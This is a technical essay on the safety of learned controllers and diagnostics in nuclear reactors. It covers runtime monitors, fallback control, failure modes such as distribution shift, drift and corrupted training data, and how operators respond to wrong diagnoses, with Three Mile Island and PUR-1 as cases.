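An environment monitor is simple when the intended range is a set of limits on measured quantities. Checking that a camera image has suitable lighting for an object-recognition model is much harder. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower range that equipment can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing more lamps. Designers could even accept only inputs they had already tested, but the model would then lose much of its value, which lies in handling new cases.

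Adelard also distinguishes three regions. In the safe region, the plant meets its safety requirements. In the effective region, the supplier has shown that the component does its job. The operational region covers the conditions of normal use and should lie inside the other two.

Suppose a learned controller is meant to operate at 90 to 100% power, its developers tested it from 80 to 100%, and the plant is safe up to 102%. At 85%, the controller has left its operational region, but it can carry on and may recover by itself. At 70%, the plant is still safe, but the controller is outside its tested range, so a monitor should hand control to a fallback. At 103%, the monitor should act however well the controller is following its instructions. Even between 80 and 100%, good performance is not certain, because a model's output can jump between two tested points.

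Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over, since a plant would probably use AI only for a task that conventional software can't do. It expects the handover to go to a person. But a fallback controller doesn't have to do the same task. A simple controller that holds power steady can replace a learned one that follows changes in demand. A person may also be too slow. If an operator needed 60 seconds to take over in the pressure example, and pressure rose by 5 psi a second, the switch would have to begin at 2060 psig, well below the normal pressure of 2235 psig.

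### Detectors that share the model's weaknesses

Some environment monitors are themselves learned, and they raise an alarm when new inputs look unfamiliar compared with the training data. Adelard objects that such a monitor depends on the same data as the model it monitors, so it may share the model's blind spots. All such methods assume that the training data has the same distribution as the operational data, and some of them make the model less accurate.

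Health monitors have a similar problem because their confidence scores almost always come from the model or depend on its outputs. Developers can train the model to produce a score, derive one from the strength of its output, or check whether the output stays stable when the inputs change slightly. A model that has learned to treat a dangerous pattern as harmless may do so with high confidence. Adelard therefore warns against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations, and advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

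Detectors can still be useful because they can catch some mistakes early, before the pressure or temperature has moved. Suppose a learned controller makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year, half of them because of gaps in its training data. A detector catches 90% of the other mistakes but only 10% of those caused by the gaps, so it misses 10 a year. If a separate switch based on measured pressure independently misses 1 mistake in 1000, the two together miss 0.01 a year, compared with 0.02 for the switch alone. Adding the detector halves the remaining risk, but it would be a very poor replacement for the switch. Its false alarms do fairly little harm, since each one causes only a period under the simple controller.

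A detector can avoid the problem of shared training data by using physical equations. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe one at Purdue's research reactor. A Kalman filter, which combines a physical model with incoming measurements, predicts the next neutron reading. For a single measurement, the detector squares the prediction error ν and divides it by the expected variance S:

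g = ν² / S

A threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm on 5% of healthy readings, or 180 an hour at one reading a second. Theos and colleagues therefore allow for an extra margin on the threshold and count alarms over time. The detector can still be wrong if its equations are wrong, but gaps in a learned controller's training data do not affect it.

### Automated power control at PUR-1

In 2026, researchers from three institutions tested remote and automatic power control on this reactor. Idaho National Laboratory reported the test on 13 July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), and Patel reported it in September. The team linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. From Idaho, they sent commands to an auxiliary rod to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand.

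| Part | Learned or fixed | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Digital control loop | Fixed | Adjusted power automatically in the first stage |
| Reinforcement-learning model | Learned | Made the loop more autonomous in the second stage |
| Auxiliary rod | Fixed equipment | Changed the power by a small amount |
| Reactor's own safety systems | Fixed | Kept the final say throughout |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The laboratory's account implies, but does not quite state, that the model's commands also moved the real rod. The account gives no figures for how closely either controller held the power, so the test is evidence that the connection worked, but not that the learned model was better.

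Theos and colleagues explain that the platform receives measurements from the reactor's own control system through a one-way link and sends commands only to a separate testbed in the reactor pool. The testbed has its own controller and moves the auxiliary rod, a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium extension. A wrong command could disturb the reactor but could not withdraw its control rods or reach the circuits that trip it. The control system's supplier, Curtiss-Wright, confirms that the reactor trips automatically if certain quantities exceed their limits.

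The rod's small effect physically limits what the learned model can do, but it does not by itself limit the power. Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from a steady state. At PUR-1, a reactivity of about 0.0075 would let the power surge in a fraction of a second, because the reaction would no longer depend on the neutrons released with a delay after fission. Adding only 0.001 avoids such a surge, but by the equation Theos and colleagues use to calibrate the rod, the power would still double about every 38 seconds if nothing opposed it. Their predictive controller, a separate option from the learned one, therefore has limits on power, reactivity and the rate of change. They describe no such limits for the reinforcement-learning controller and no automatic switch from it to the fixed loop, so the platform as described is not a full Simplex system.

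A switch of that kind would need good predictions. Over two cycles of raising and lowering the power, the digital twin's estimate of reactor power differed from the measured value by 9.2% on average. The error at any one moment could be larger, so the switching logic would need a wide margin. Sending encrypted measurements also took about 390 milliseconds of the one-second control cycle, and if commands took as long to return, only 220 milliseconds would remain for all calculations. The rod's position sensor gave false readings because its ultrasound reflected off nearby objects. Unlike a mechanical stop, software that limits the rod's travel would have to rely on such a sensor.

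PUR-1 is a low-risk place for these experiments. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to that of roughly ten microwave ovens. One second after a trip from 10 kilowatts, the core produces at most about 640 watts of decay heat, and the pool cools it without pumps. A large power reactor has much more decay heat to remove after a trip, so relying on the trip to correct a learned controller would have greater consequences there.

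### What ADANES has proposed and built

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has proposed a much wider role for AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). The system is meant to breed fuel, convert long-lived waste into other elements and generate power. Its reactor would be subcritical, so the chain reaction would die away unless an accelerator kept supplying neutrons.

On 17 July 2026, the academy presented a plan for using AI in ADANES, from design to maintenance (the date is from the Shanghai government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*, 2026). The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists five layers: shared data, models of the physical system, control of that system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The designers want to make AI less opaque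 and unpredictable by combining data with physical models and expert knowledge. CiADS, the test facility for ADANES, is still under construction. The two announcements have nearly the same text, and neither reports a learned controller running a reactor or specifies how much authority one would have.

A subcritical reactor has a simple way to stop fission, since operators or a protection system can switch off the accelerator beam. The fuel still gives off decay heat afterwards. In normal operation, the steady power P depends on both the neutron supply S and the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission:

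P ∝ S / (1 − k)

If k rises from 0.97 to 0.98, the power rises by half with no change in the beam. Limiting the beam current would therefore not be enough to limit the power, especially if the AI system could also affect k. The beam shutoff would need its own measurement of power.

The "continuous evolution" layer could be the hardest to justify if it means that models keep learning in operation. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to predict how such a model will change, and would use one only where the plant can tolerate any future behaviour by the model. At ADANES, that would mean fixed limits on beam and power that the model could neither change nor learn to bypass.

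## New ways for protection to fail

Designers can put limits and fallbacks around a learned component only where they expect it to fail. A learned diagnostic also adds failures that conventional equipment doesn't have, and some affect the plant without involving the trip circuit. Engineers can trace how each failure might develop, but they can't yet estimate how often it would happen. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), published by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

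### Accidents unlike the training data

A learned diagnostic has the least data on the most serious accidents. New reactor designs have hardly any operating history, so *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) favours using a simulated plant to learn how they would behave. If a real accident differs from the simulated ones, the diagnostic may give a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. Attieh, Gribok and colleagues point out in *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety* that a standard classifier assigns an unknown event to the closest pattern it has learned. A leak in an unfamiliar place might appear on the operators' screen as a pump fault while the plant continues to lose water.

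In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a network developed for NAMAC. The network estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel in a simulated EBR-II from the coolant flow and one sodium temperature. They trained it on 125 simulated losses of flow and tested it on three sets of 255. They also added a filter that rejects an estimate if too few training examples resemble it.

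| Test accidents | Estimates wrong by more than 10°C | Estimates the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 16% | 25% |
| More severe | 21% | 68% |
| Milder | 24% | 59% |

The milder accidents produced the most errors, so an accident can be unfamiliar without being severe. Nearly all the flows and temperatures in that set were within the training ranges, but they often occurred in unfamiliar combinations. A monitor that checked each measurement only against its training range would have accepted almost all of them.

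According to the published counts, the filter accepted no estimate that was wrong by more than 10°C, although the counts for the more severe accidents contradict each other. But it rejected 46% of the correct estimates in the milder accidents, so the diagnostic would often have withheld a good estimate. The researchers also tried tuning the filter to reject every bad estimate in the training data and as few good ones as possible. It then accepted about 500 bad estimates in the test set most like the training data.

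Measuring the distance from the training data can also miss errors. The developers of the accident-forecasting model in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* used 9900 simulated scenarios. To screen a forecast, they calculate how far each predicted plant state z is from the training average μ:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (z − μ))

Here Σ⁺ is a form of inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The developers then average D over the whole forecast. A wrong forecast can stay close to the training data throughout, and averaging can hide a brief departure from it. If D is 1 at 190 time steps and 20 at the other two, the average is only 1.2. The calculation also leaves out whether each safety system is on or off.

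Distribution shift can happen in normal operation too. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) describes a network that predicts the readings of neutron detectors inside the core, and warns that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling the reaction could change the data substantially. The three regulators give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An owner might want to reuse it in a room of safety equipment, where conditions differ from those in its training data.

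A conventional pressure trip still works in all these cases because its limit doesn't depend on training data, but the plant loses the early warning and the benefit of anything that relied on it.

### An accident mistaken for a faulty sensor

When one channel gives a different reading from the other three, the cause is usually a faulty sensor. Suppose a plant has one such fault a year, and an accident that produces the same pattern of readings once in 1000 years. A model that always classified the pattern as a sensor fault would be right 99.9% of the time and wrong in every such accident. Training for overall accuracy pushes a model towards that answer. Established methods for monitoring sensors don't solve the problem, because engineers developed them for steady operation, to lengthen the time between calibrations.

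A hypothetical pressurised-water reactor has four coolant loops, with one temperature channel in each. Water leaves the core at 320°C, a channel votes to trip at 326°C, and a trip needs two votes. Debris gradually blocks the flow on one side of the core, so the temperature rises by 2°C a minute in loop A, 1°C in B, 0.6°C in C and 0.4°C in D.

Once a minute, a learned diagnostic predicts each channel's reading from the others still in service and bypasses any channel whose reading differs from the prediction by more than 2°C. The predictions are close to the average of the other channels. A fixed limit outside the model allows only one bypass at a time.

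| Minute | A (°C) | B (°C) | C (°C) | D (°C) | Without the diagnostic | With the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 | No votes | No votes |
| 1 | 322 | 321 | 320.6 | 320.4 | No votes | No votes |
| 2 | 324 | 322 | 321.2 | 320.8 | No votes | Diagnostic bypasses A |
| 3 | 326 | 323 | 321.8 | 321.2 | A votes | No votes |
| 4 | 328 | 324 | 322.4 | 321.6 | One vote | No votes |
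| 5 | 330 | 325 | 323 | 322 | One vote | Fixed limit prevents a bypass of B |
| 6 | 332 | 326 | 323.6 | 322.4 | B votes and the reactor trips | B votes |
| 7 | 334 | 327 | 324.2 | 322.8 | Shut down | One vote |
| 8 | 336 | 328 | 324.8 | 323.2 | Shut down | One vote |
| 9 | 338 | 329 | 325.4 | 323.6 | Shut down | One vote |
| 10 | 340 | 330 | 326 | 324 | Shut down | C votes and the reactor trips |

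(From minute 7, the temperatures are those with the diagnostic.)

The diagnostic delays a valid trip by four minutes. Loop A reaches 340°C instead of 332°C, and at normal pressure the water would boil at about 345°C. In a real plant, a different trip signal might act sooner.

The limit on bypasses prevents a longer delay. If both A and B were bypassed, the reactor would not trip until D reached 326°C at minute 15. If the software tripped a suspect channel instead of bypassing it, the reactor would trip at minute 6, as it would without the diagnostic, but false trips would be more likely.

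Rejecting a true reading can also do harm after a trip. Researchers have connected a network that detects faulty sensors to another that identifies the accident, so that bad readings do not spoil the identification. If the first network rejects a true reading, the second may misidentify the accident. Choi and Lee (2020) explain that the identification determines all the tasks that follow.

### One model in many places

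If every channel runs a copy of the same model, they all miss the same accidents, as they would with any identical software. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that AI systems installed at several sites can also fail from a common cause. Suppose conditions the model can't recognise arise once in 100 reactor-years. A single reactor might never meet them, but a fleet of 20 reactors with the same model would meet them about once every five years.

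Sharing a model also has an advantage, since an error at one plant can serve as a warning to the other 19, but only if somebody notices it.

Developers could train each copy on a different part of the data, or on the same data in a different order. Adelard considers the effect of such small changes unpredictable, and developers would have to test every copy separately. The copies would still share any mistake in the requirements or the original data. Different sensors and separately produced training data would probably help more.

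### Retraining, drift and corrupted data

Retraining can introduce new errors even when it reduces the total. Suppose the old version was wrong in 100 of 10,000 test cases and the new version is wrong in 80. The new version may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 30 others. If the operators know the old weaknesses and have other alarms to cover them, the plant could be less well protected against the 30 new errors. Adelard therefore says that owners may have to repeat both the hazard analysis and the tests after an update. Leaving the model alone can also be unsafe, because the plant around it changes, for example when technicians install a new type of transmitter.

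Frequent retraining can also hide slow drift. Suppose the readings of all four pressure transmitters drift a further 0.5 psi below the true pressure each month. The diagnostic compares them with the pressure implied by the pressuriser temperature, and raises an alarm when the difference is 4 psi from normal. Without retraining, the alarm sounds in the eighth month. If developers retrain the diagnostic every month on the latest readings, the difference is never more than 0.5 psi from the new normal, and the alarm never sounds. After two years the transmitters read 12 psi too low, so the high-pressure trip acts at a true pressure of 2397 psig instead of 2385. Calibration against an independent pressure source would reveal the drift, unless the owner has stopped calibrating because the diagnostic found nothing wrong.

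Shorthill and colleagues tested a much faster drift, of 0.1°C a second, in a sodium temperature reading during a loss of flow. About 65% of the fuel-temperature estimates were wrong by more than 10°C. The filter rejected all of these, as well as 54% of the correct ones. It could detect the errors because it compared the readings with fixed training data. Retraining on the drifting readings would have weakened that comparison.

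According to Adelard, training on a wider range of data can make a model more resistant to drift but less accurate. Owners could also monitor the model in service, but NIST (2026), the American standards institute, describes the methods for doing this as still immature. It lists drift detection among the barriers to effective monitoring.

Corrupted training data can make a model misdiagnose a particular fault. Suppose a million training examples include only 200 of a certain feedwater fault, and an attacker relabels all 200 as sensor faults. Even if the model then gets every such fault wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. If the test examples come from the same altered records, the model can pass its tests. When the real fault occurs, technicians may check a healthy sensor while the water level falls. A separate low-level trip would still work. Honest mistakes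 can have similar effects. For example, a clock error between two recorders could teach the model that power falls before the control rods move.

False readings during operation can also mislead a sound model, and tests with replayed readings have shown that these can be hard to detect. A one-way link does not prevent this, because it protects only the channels.

### More demands on the protection system

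A diagnostic can make a missed trip more likely even if it isn't connected to the protection system. In an example from the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, a model analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Unnecessary turbine trips become more common, and each may trip the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often. The regulators use the example to show that an AI system with little direct effect on safety can still increase risk.

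The model could make this mistake because the maintenance was working. If technicians replace worn parts before they break, the records contain few failures, so the replacements may look unnecessary.

If the plant needs d trips a year and the protection system misses a fraction u of them, then

expected missed trips a year = d × u

With u = 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Demands for a trip | Expected missed trips per million reactor-years |
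|---|---|
| One every two years | 50 |
| One a year | 100 |
| Two a year | 200 |

Doubling the number of demands doubles the expected number of missed trips. Tests of the protection system would not reveal the increase, because u is the same in every row. If all 94 American reactors went from one demand every two years to one a year, the average time between missed trips across the fleet would fall from about 213 years to 106.

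If one missed trip in ten damages the core, the same change raises each reactor's annual probability of core damage by 5 in a million. The additional successful trips raise it by about another 1 in a million, based on the NRC's estimate for an ordinary trip at Millstone 3.

In practice u might change too. Each trip exercises the breakers and control rods, which may reveal a hidden fault, but frequent trips also add wear.

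The owner could count demands to find out whether the model's advice was bad, but with only one plant this would be slow. Even at the old rate of one demand every two years, a plant has a 26% chance of at least two demands in two years. If bad advice doubled the rate, twenty plants using the same model would have about 20 demands in a year instead of 10, which would be hard to explain by chance.

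Relaxing inspections can also lead to more demands on the protection system. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2025) describes a pilot exercise that considered having AI define plant maintenance autonomously. A British trial explored using AI and plant data to support claims about structural integrity, according to Operations Engineer.

Suppose inspectors can first detect a crack in a cooling pipe six years before the pipe would break, and each inspection has a 10% chance of missing it. Inspections every two years give three chances to find the crack. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three inspections miss it is 0.1%. Inspections every six years give only one chance, so the chance of missing the crack is 10%. To make up the difference, a learned diagnostic would have to detect 99% of the cracks that the single inspection misses. Otherwise more pipes would break, and the protection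 and emergency cooling systems would have to respond to more real accidents.

### Running closer to the limits

An owner might use a more accurate diagnostic to justify running the reactor with less margin, just as they might with a learned formula for the boiling limit. They could use the neutron-flux network this way, since plants need accurate predictions of the power distribution to maintain their margins, and poor predictions can force them to reduce power.

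Suppose fuel damage begins at a local power of 100 units, and the worst accident adds 15 units before the control rods take effect. With an operating limit of 80, the fuel reaches at most 95. The owner then shows that the model's errors are small and raises the limit to 84, so the fuel should reach at most 99. Later, a new fuel design makes the model underestimate the power by 3 units. When the model's estimate is 84, the true power is 87, and the accident takes it to 102, so the trip no longer prevents fuel damage even though it occurs when it should.

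Regulators and industry staff considered this kind of use in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) exercise on real-time monitoring. According to Nuclear News, they emphasised diverse and redundant barriers, and one option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model. In the example, a separate physical calculation might detect the 3-unit error if it did not rely on the same assumptions about the fuel. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where the safety consequences are high.

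### What published hazard analyses have found

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such chains of events before they happen. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses engineers want to prevent and examines the commands and feedback between parts of the system, including people. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), STPA does not focus on failures or their likelihood. It therefore suits the turbine example, in which the protection system works normally but has to act more often. An NRC document describes STPA as potentially more effective than FMEA for hazards with systemic causes.

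*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) lists four ways a command can be unsafe under STPA. The table applies them to a diagnostic that can bypass a channel.

| Unsafe command | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A channel stuck in trip stays in the vote | False trip |
| Given when not needed | The diagnostic bypasses a working channel | Late or missed trip |
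| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The diagnostic bypasses one channel before technicians restore another | Too few working channels |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | A repaired channel stays bypassed | Less redundancy than the staff expect |

Published analyses of learned components in nuclear plants are scarce. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to study how AI and operators might transfer control of a small reactor. In one unsafe action, the AI system asks the operator to take over only after the process has entered a critical phase. In another, the system stops checking for faults before the operator has fully taken control. Possible causes include gaps in the training data, too much incoming data and noise that the software treats as a signal. The analysis covers generic functions rather than a specific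 reactor and gives no probabilities.

The NRC has applied STPA to a reactor protection system, including the operators' command to enable a bypass, but that system has no learned component. There seems to be no published FMEA of a learned diagnostic connected to a reactor protection system.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed STPA studies from several industries and found that none divided a system into parts smaller than a whole component. At that level, engineers can identify a wrong bypass as dangerous, but they cannot tell which gap in the training data would cause it. The paper proposes a more detailed method, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on an automatic braking system that uses reinforcement learning.

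Adelard does not expect any list of an AI component's failures to be complete. It recommends examining the system from several viewpoints, including those of operators and suppliers, and repeating the analysis as new kinds of failure are discovered.

### Which existing defences still work

| Failure | Mechanism | Existing defence | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar accident | The model matches it to the wrong pattern | Trips at fixed limits | Yes, if they do not use the model's output |
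| Accident classified as a sensor fault | The diagnostic bypasses a true reading | Voting between channels | Partly; the trip may be late or missed |
| Same model in every channel | All copies make the same error | Redundant channels | Not against this error; a separate trip may work |
| Same model across a fleet | Many plants have the same blind spot | Sharing of operating experience | Only after someone notices the error |
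| Retraining | New errors replace old ones | Testing before installation | Partly; tests cover only a sample of inputs |
| Drift learned as normal | Retraining moves the reference | Independent calibration | Yes, if the owner keeps doing it |
| Corrupted training data | Wrong labels hide a fault | Tests on separate examples | Not if those examples have the same wrong labels |
| Corrupted live data | False readings resemble normal ones | Comparison with independent sensors | Often, unless the false data are consistent across them |
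| Less turbine maintenance | The reactor needs more trips | Reactor protection system | Yes, but more demands mean more expected missed trips |
| Relaxed inspection | More cracks go undetected | Protection and emergency cooling | Yes, but they face more real accidents |
| Operation closer to limits | A model error uses up the remaining margin | Trip at a fixed setpoint | The trip works but may not prevent damage |

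## Operators who act on a learned diagnosis

Adelard points out that a diagnostic that cannot trip a plant can still affect safety through the people who interpret its output. Operators control the pumps and the trip breakers, and a convincing but wrong diagnosis gives them a reason to stop emergency cooling that has started correctly. Operators made this kind of mistake without a computer diagnosis in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American power reactor.

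### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carried heat away from its reactor. The pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to limit it. The valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open. The times below come from the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

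| Time after the loss of feedwater | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | Relief valve opens |
| 9–12 seconds | Reactor trips on high pressure |
| 12–15 seconds | Pressure falls far enough for the valve to close, but it stays open |
| 1 minute | Water level in the pressuriser begins to rise |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4.5 minutes | Operators stop one injection pump |
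| 6 minutes | Water in the cooling circuit boils |
| 10.5 minutes | Operators stop a second injection pump |
| 11–12 minutes | Operators restart injection, which they later run intermittently |
| 75 and 100 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps |
| 105–120 minutes | Core begins to heat up |
| About 140 minutes | Operators isolate the relief valve |

The automatic systems had tripped the reactor and started the injection as designed. The operators cut the injection back because they believed the cooling circuit was too full.

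Two indications misled the operators. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only the electrical signal to the valve. The other was the water level in the pressuriser. The reactor vessel had no level instrument because it was normally full, so, as the NRC explains, the staff assumed that a high enough level in the pressuriser meant that water covered the core. In this accident the assumption was false. Steam escaped through the open valve, the pressure fell, and water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The new steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

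The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a small change in volume causes a large change in pressure. If their diagnosis had been right, reducing the injection would have been reasonable.

Other readings contradicted it. The margin to boiling is

ΔT = T_sat(p) − T

where T is the water temperature and T_sat(p) the boiling point at pressure p. Fifteen seconds into the accident, the hottest water was at about 322°C and the margin was about 20°C. At six minutes the pressure was down to 1350 psig, at which water boils at about 307°C, and the water was at 307°C. The margin had gone, which cannot happen in a circuit that is simply too full.

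The coolant pumps later began to vibrate, so the operators switched them off to prevent damage. Steam in the pipes then prevented the remaining water from circulating naturally, and about half the core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. An earlier event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports the commission. Derivan, the shift supervisor there, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* how a loss of feedwater and a stuck relief valve began almost the same sequence in September 1977, 18 months before the accident. That reactor was at low power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. A different crew had faced the same misleading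 water level, so the problem went beyond the people on shift at Three Mile Island.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told owners of similar plants to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Once low pressure had started the high-pressure injection, it had to keep running until one of two conditions held:

- both low-pressure injection pumps were each delivering more than 1000 gallons (3800 litres) a minute, and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes
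- high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main coolant pipes was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point

If the margin to boiling later fell below 50°F, the operators had to start injecting again. Neither condition required the operators to identify a fault. At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the first pump after two and a half minutes of injection, when the margin was well under 50°F. This rule would have forbidden them to stop it, however sure they were of the cause.

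Most emergency procedures used to be written for particular events, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, argued that it would be unwise to concentrate on the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, because the next serious threat would be different. They listed ten safety functions, such as those that prevent the core from melting. Plants generally have at least two ways to carry out each function, and operators can work through the functions even if they cannot identify the event. The NRC came to require procedures that allow operators to limit an accident "without first having diagnosed the specific event".

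In the Westinghouse version, described in a document held by the NRC, operators check six critical safety functions in a fixed order.

| Priority | Function | What the operators check, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The chain reaction has stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | Water is cooling the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can remove the heat |
| 4 | Integrity | Pressure and cooling rate are not threatening the reactor vessel |
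| 5 | Containment | The building is holding in any radioactive material |
| 6 | Inventory | The cooling circuit holds the right amount of water |

For each function, a small decision tree uses a few measurements to reach one of four results, from "satisfied" to "jeopardy". The operators at Three Mile Island had in effect put inventory, the last of these functions, ahead of core cooling.

Failsafe priority also applies to operators. They restore cooling when the margin to boiling is gone, whatever the cause, just as a bistable trips its channel at a pressure limit. They diagnose the cause later, as the crew at Millstone 3 did.

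Symptom-based procedures have weaknesses too. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms. For example, a broken coolant pipe and a broken steam-generator tube both lower the pressure, but a broken tube can carry radioactive water out of the containment, so operators have to isolate that steam generator. Following the procedures strictly may not be best either. In three studies on a full-scope reactor simulator, most decisions crews made on their own initiative improved safety, and crews that complied more strictly performed worse.

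Operators at the Point Lepreau plant in Canada still relied on diagnosis in some cases. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks. Operators use an event-specific procedure if they recognise the cause and a procedure exists for it. The other track covers cases such as critical safety parameters being outside their defined limits.

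### How a confident diagnosis could reverse the order

A learned classifier nearly always outputs a cause. Where operators have both event-specific and symptom-based procedures, it could therefore lead them to use an event-specific one when they would otherwise have admitted that they did not know the cause and used a symptom-based one.

Suppose that emergency injection starts and a diagnostic model displays "false injection signal, 99%". Suppose also that 99 of every 100 injections are false, and that the model classifies 99% of both false and real ones correctly. When it reports a false signal, it is right about 9,999 times in 10,000. Operators could work with it for their whole careers without seeing it misclassify a real leak. But it would still misclassify 1 in 100 real leaks, reporting a false signal when the reactor needs the water.

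The advice would have some value. The possibility of continued injection raised the probability of core damage at Millstone 3 by 2.2 in a million, and at best the advice could remove that increase.

Requiring measured conditions before operators stop injection can protect against a wrong diagnosis while keeping most of the benefit of a right one. In a false injection into an intact circuit, the water should be well below its boiling point, so the operators could stop after 20 minutes without knowing the cause. In a real leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the water would be too close to boiling, so they would keep the pumps running. The diagnosis could still justify injecting for longer, but not stopping sooner. The same one-sided rule lets a learned signal add a trip but not veto one, although a technician can test that logic with a truth table and cannot test a crew that way.

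### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Studies in nuclear simulators have mostly tested whether advice helps operators. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in which nuclear operators used a system of hand-written rules on a full-scope simulator. The system improved their diagnoses and changed how they approached problems. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* also found that aided operators did better than a control group in at least some situations. It started from the premise that such a system could also make operators perform worse, either by leaving them nothing to do but follow it or by giving them one more thing to understand and check.

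A test of computerised procedures bears more directly on this danger. The software checked plant measurements for each step and showed a green tick if the condition was met or a red cross if it was not. When researchers made the checking function fail, participants noticed false crosses, which interrupt the work, but not false ticks, which let the operator move on. The participants had no operating licences, so licensed crews may do better. The result still matters for symptom-based procedures, which lose their protection if software checks the symptoms and no one verifies its results. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, likewise warn that automating procedures could significantly affect safety through its effect on operators.

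There seems to be no published figure for how often licensed reactor crews follow a wrong diagnosis from a learned model, and the clearest numbers come from medicine. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that diagnostic models have become strong but that there is still limited discussion of how to present their results to operators.

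*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made diagnoses with a decision aid. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how participants' readings of X-ray images changed after they saw an AI verdict and a heatmap highlighting areas of the image.

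| Participants | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% correct | 19.8% correct |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% correct | 24.8% correct |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% correct | 45.5% correct |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% correct | 40.0% correct |
| Radiography, all participants | Up 13.4 points | Down 4.8 points |
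| Radiography, students only | Up 13.0 points | Down 9.6 points |

The radiography figures make a good case for using advice. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, advice improves average accuracy when

13.4a > 4.8(1 − a)

which holds for any a above about 26%, or about 42% for students. But average accuracy is a poor measure for a reactor, because it can hide errors in the few cases that matter most.

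The radiologists' results give a rough idea of the possible harm. Among the most experienced, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 36.8 points. Suppose reactor operators were misled as often, and stopped injection in 37% of the real leaks that the model called false. With the rates assumed above, and a one-in-ten chance of core damage when injection stops too early, the advice adds

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.0000037

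or 3.7 in a million per injection, more than the 2.2 in a million it could save. A model that misclassified only 1 real leak in 1000 would add 0.37 and be worth having. The balance therefore depends on the model's errors in real leaks, for which there are the fewest data.

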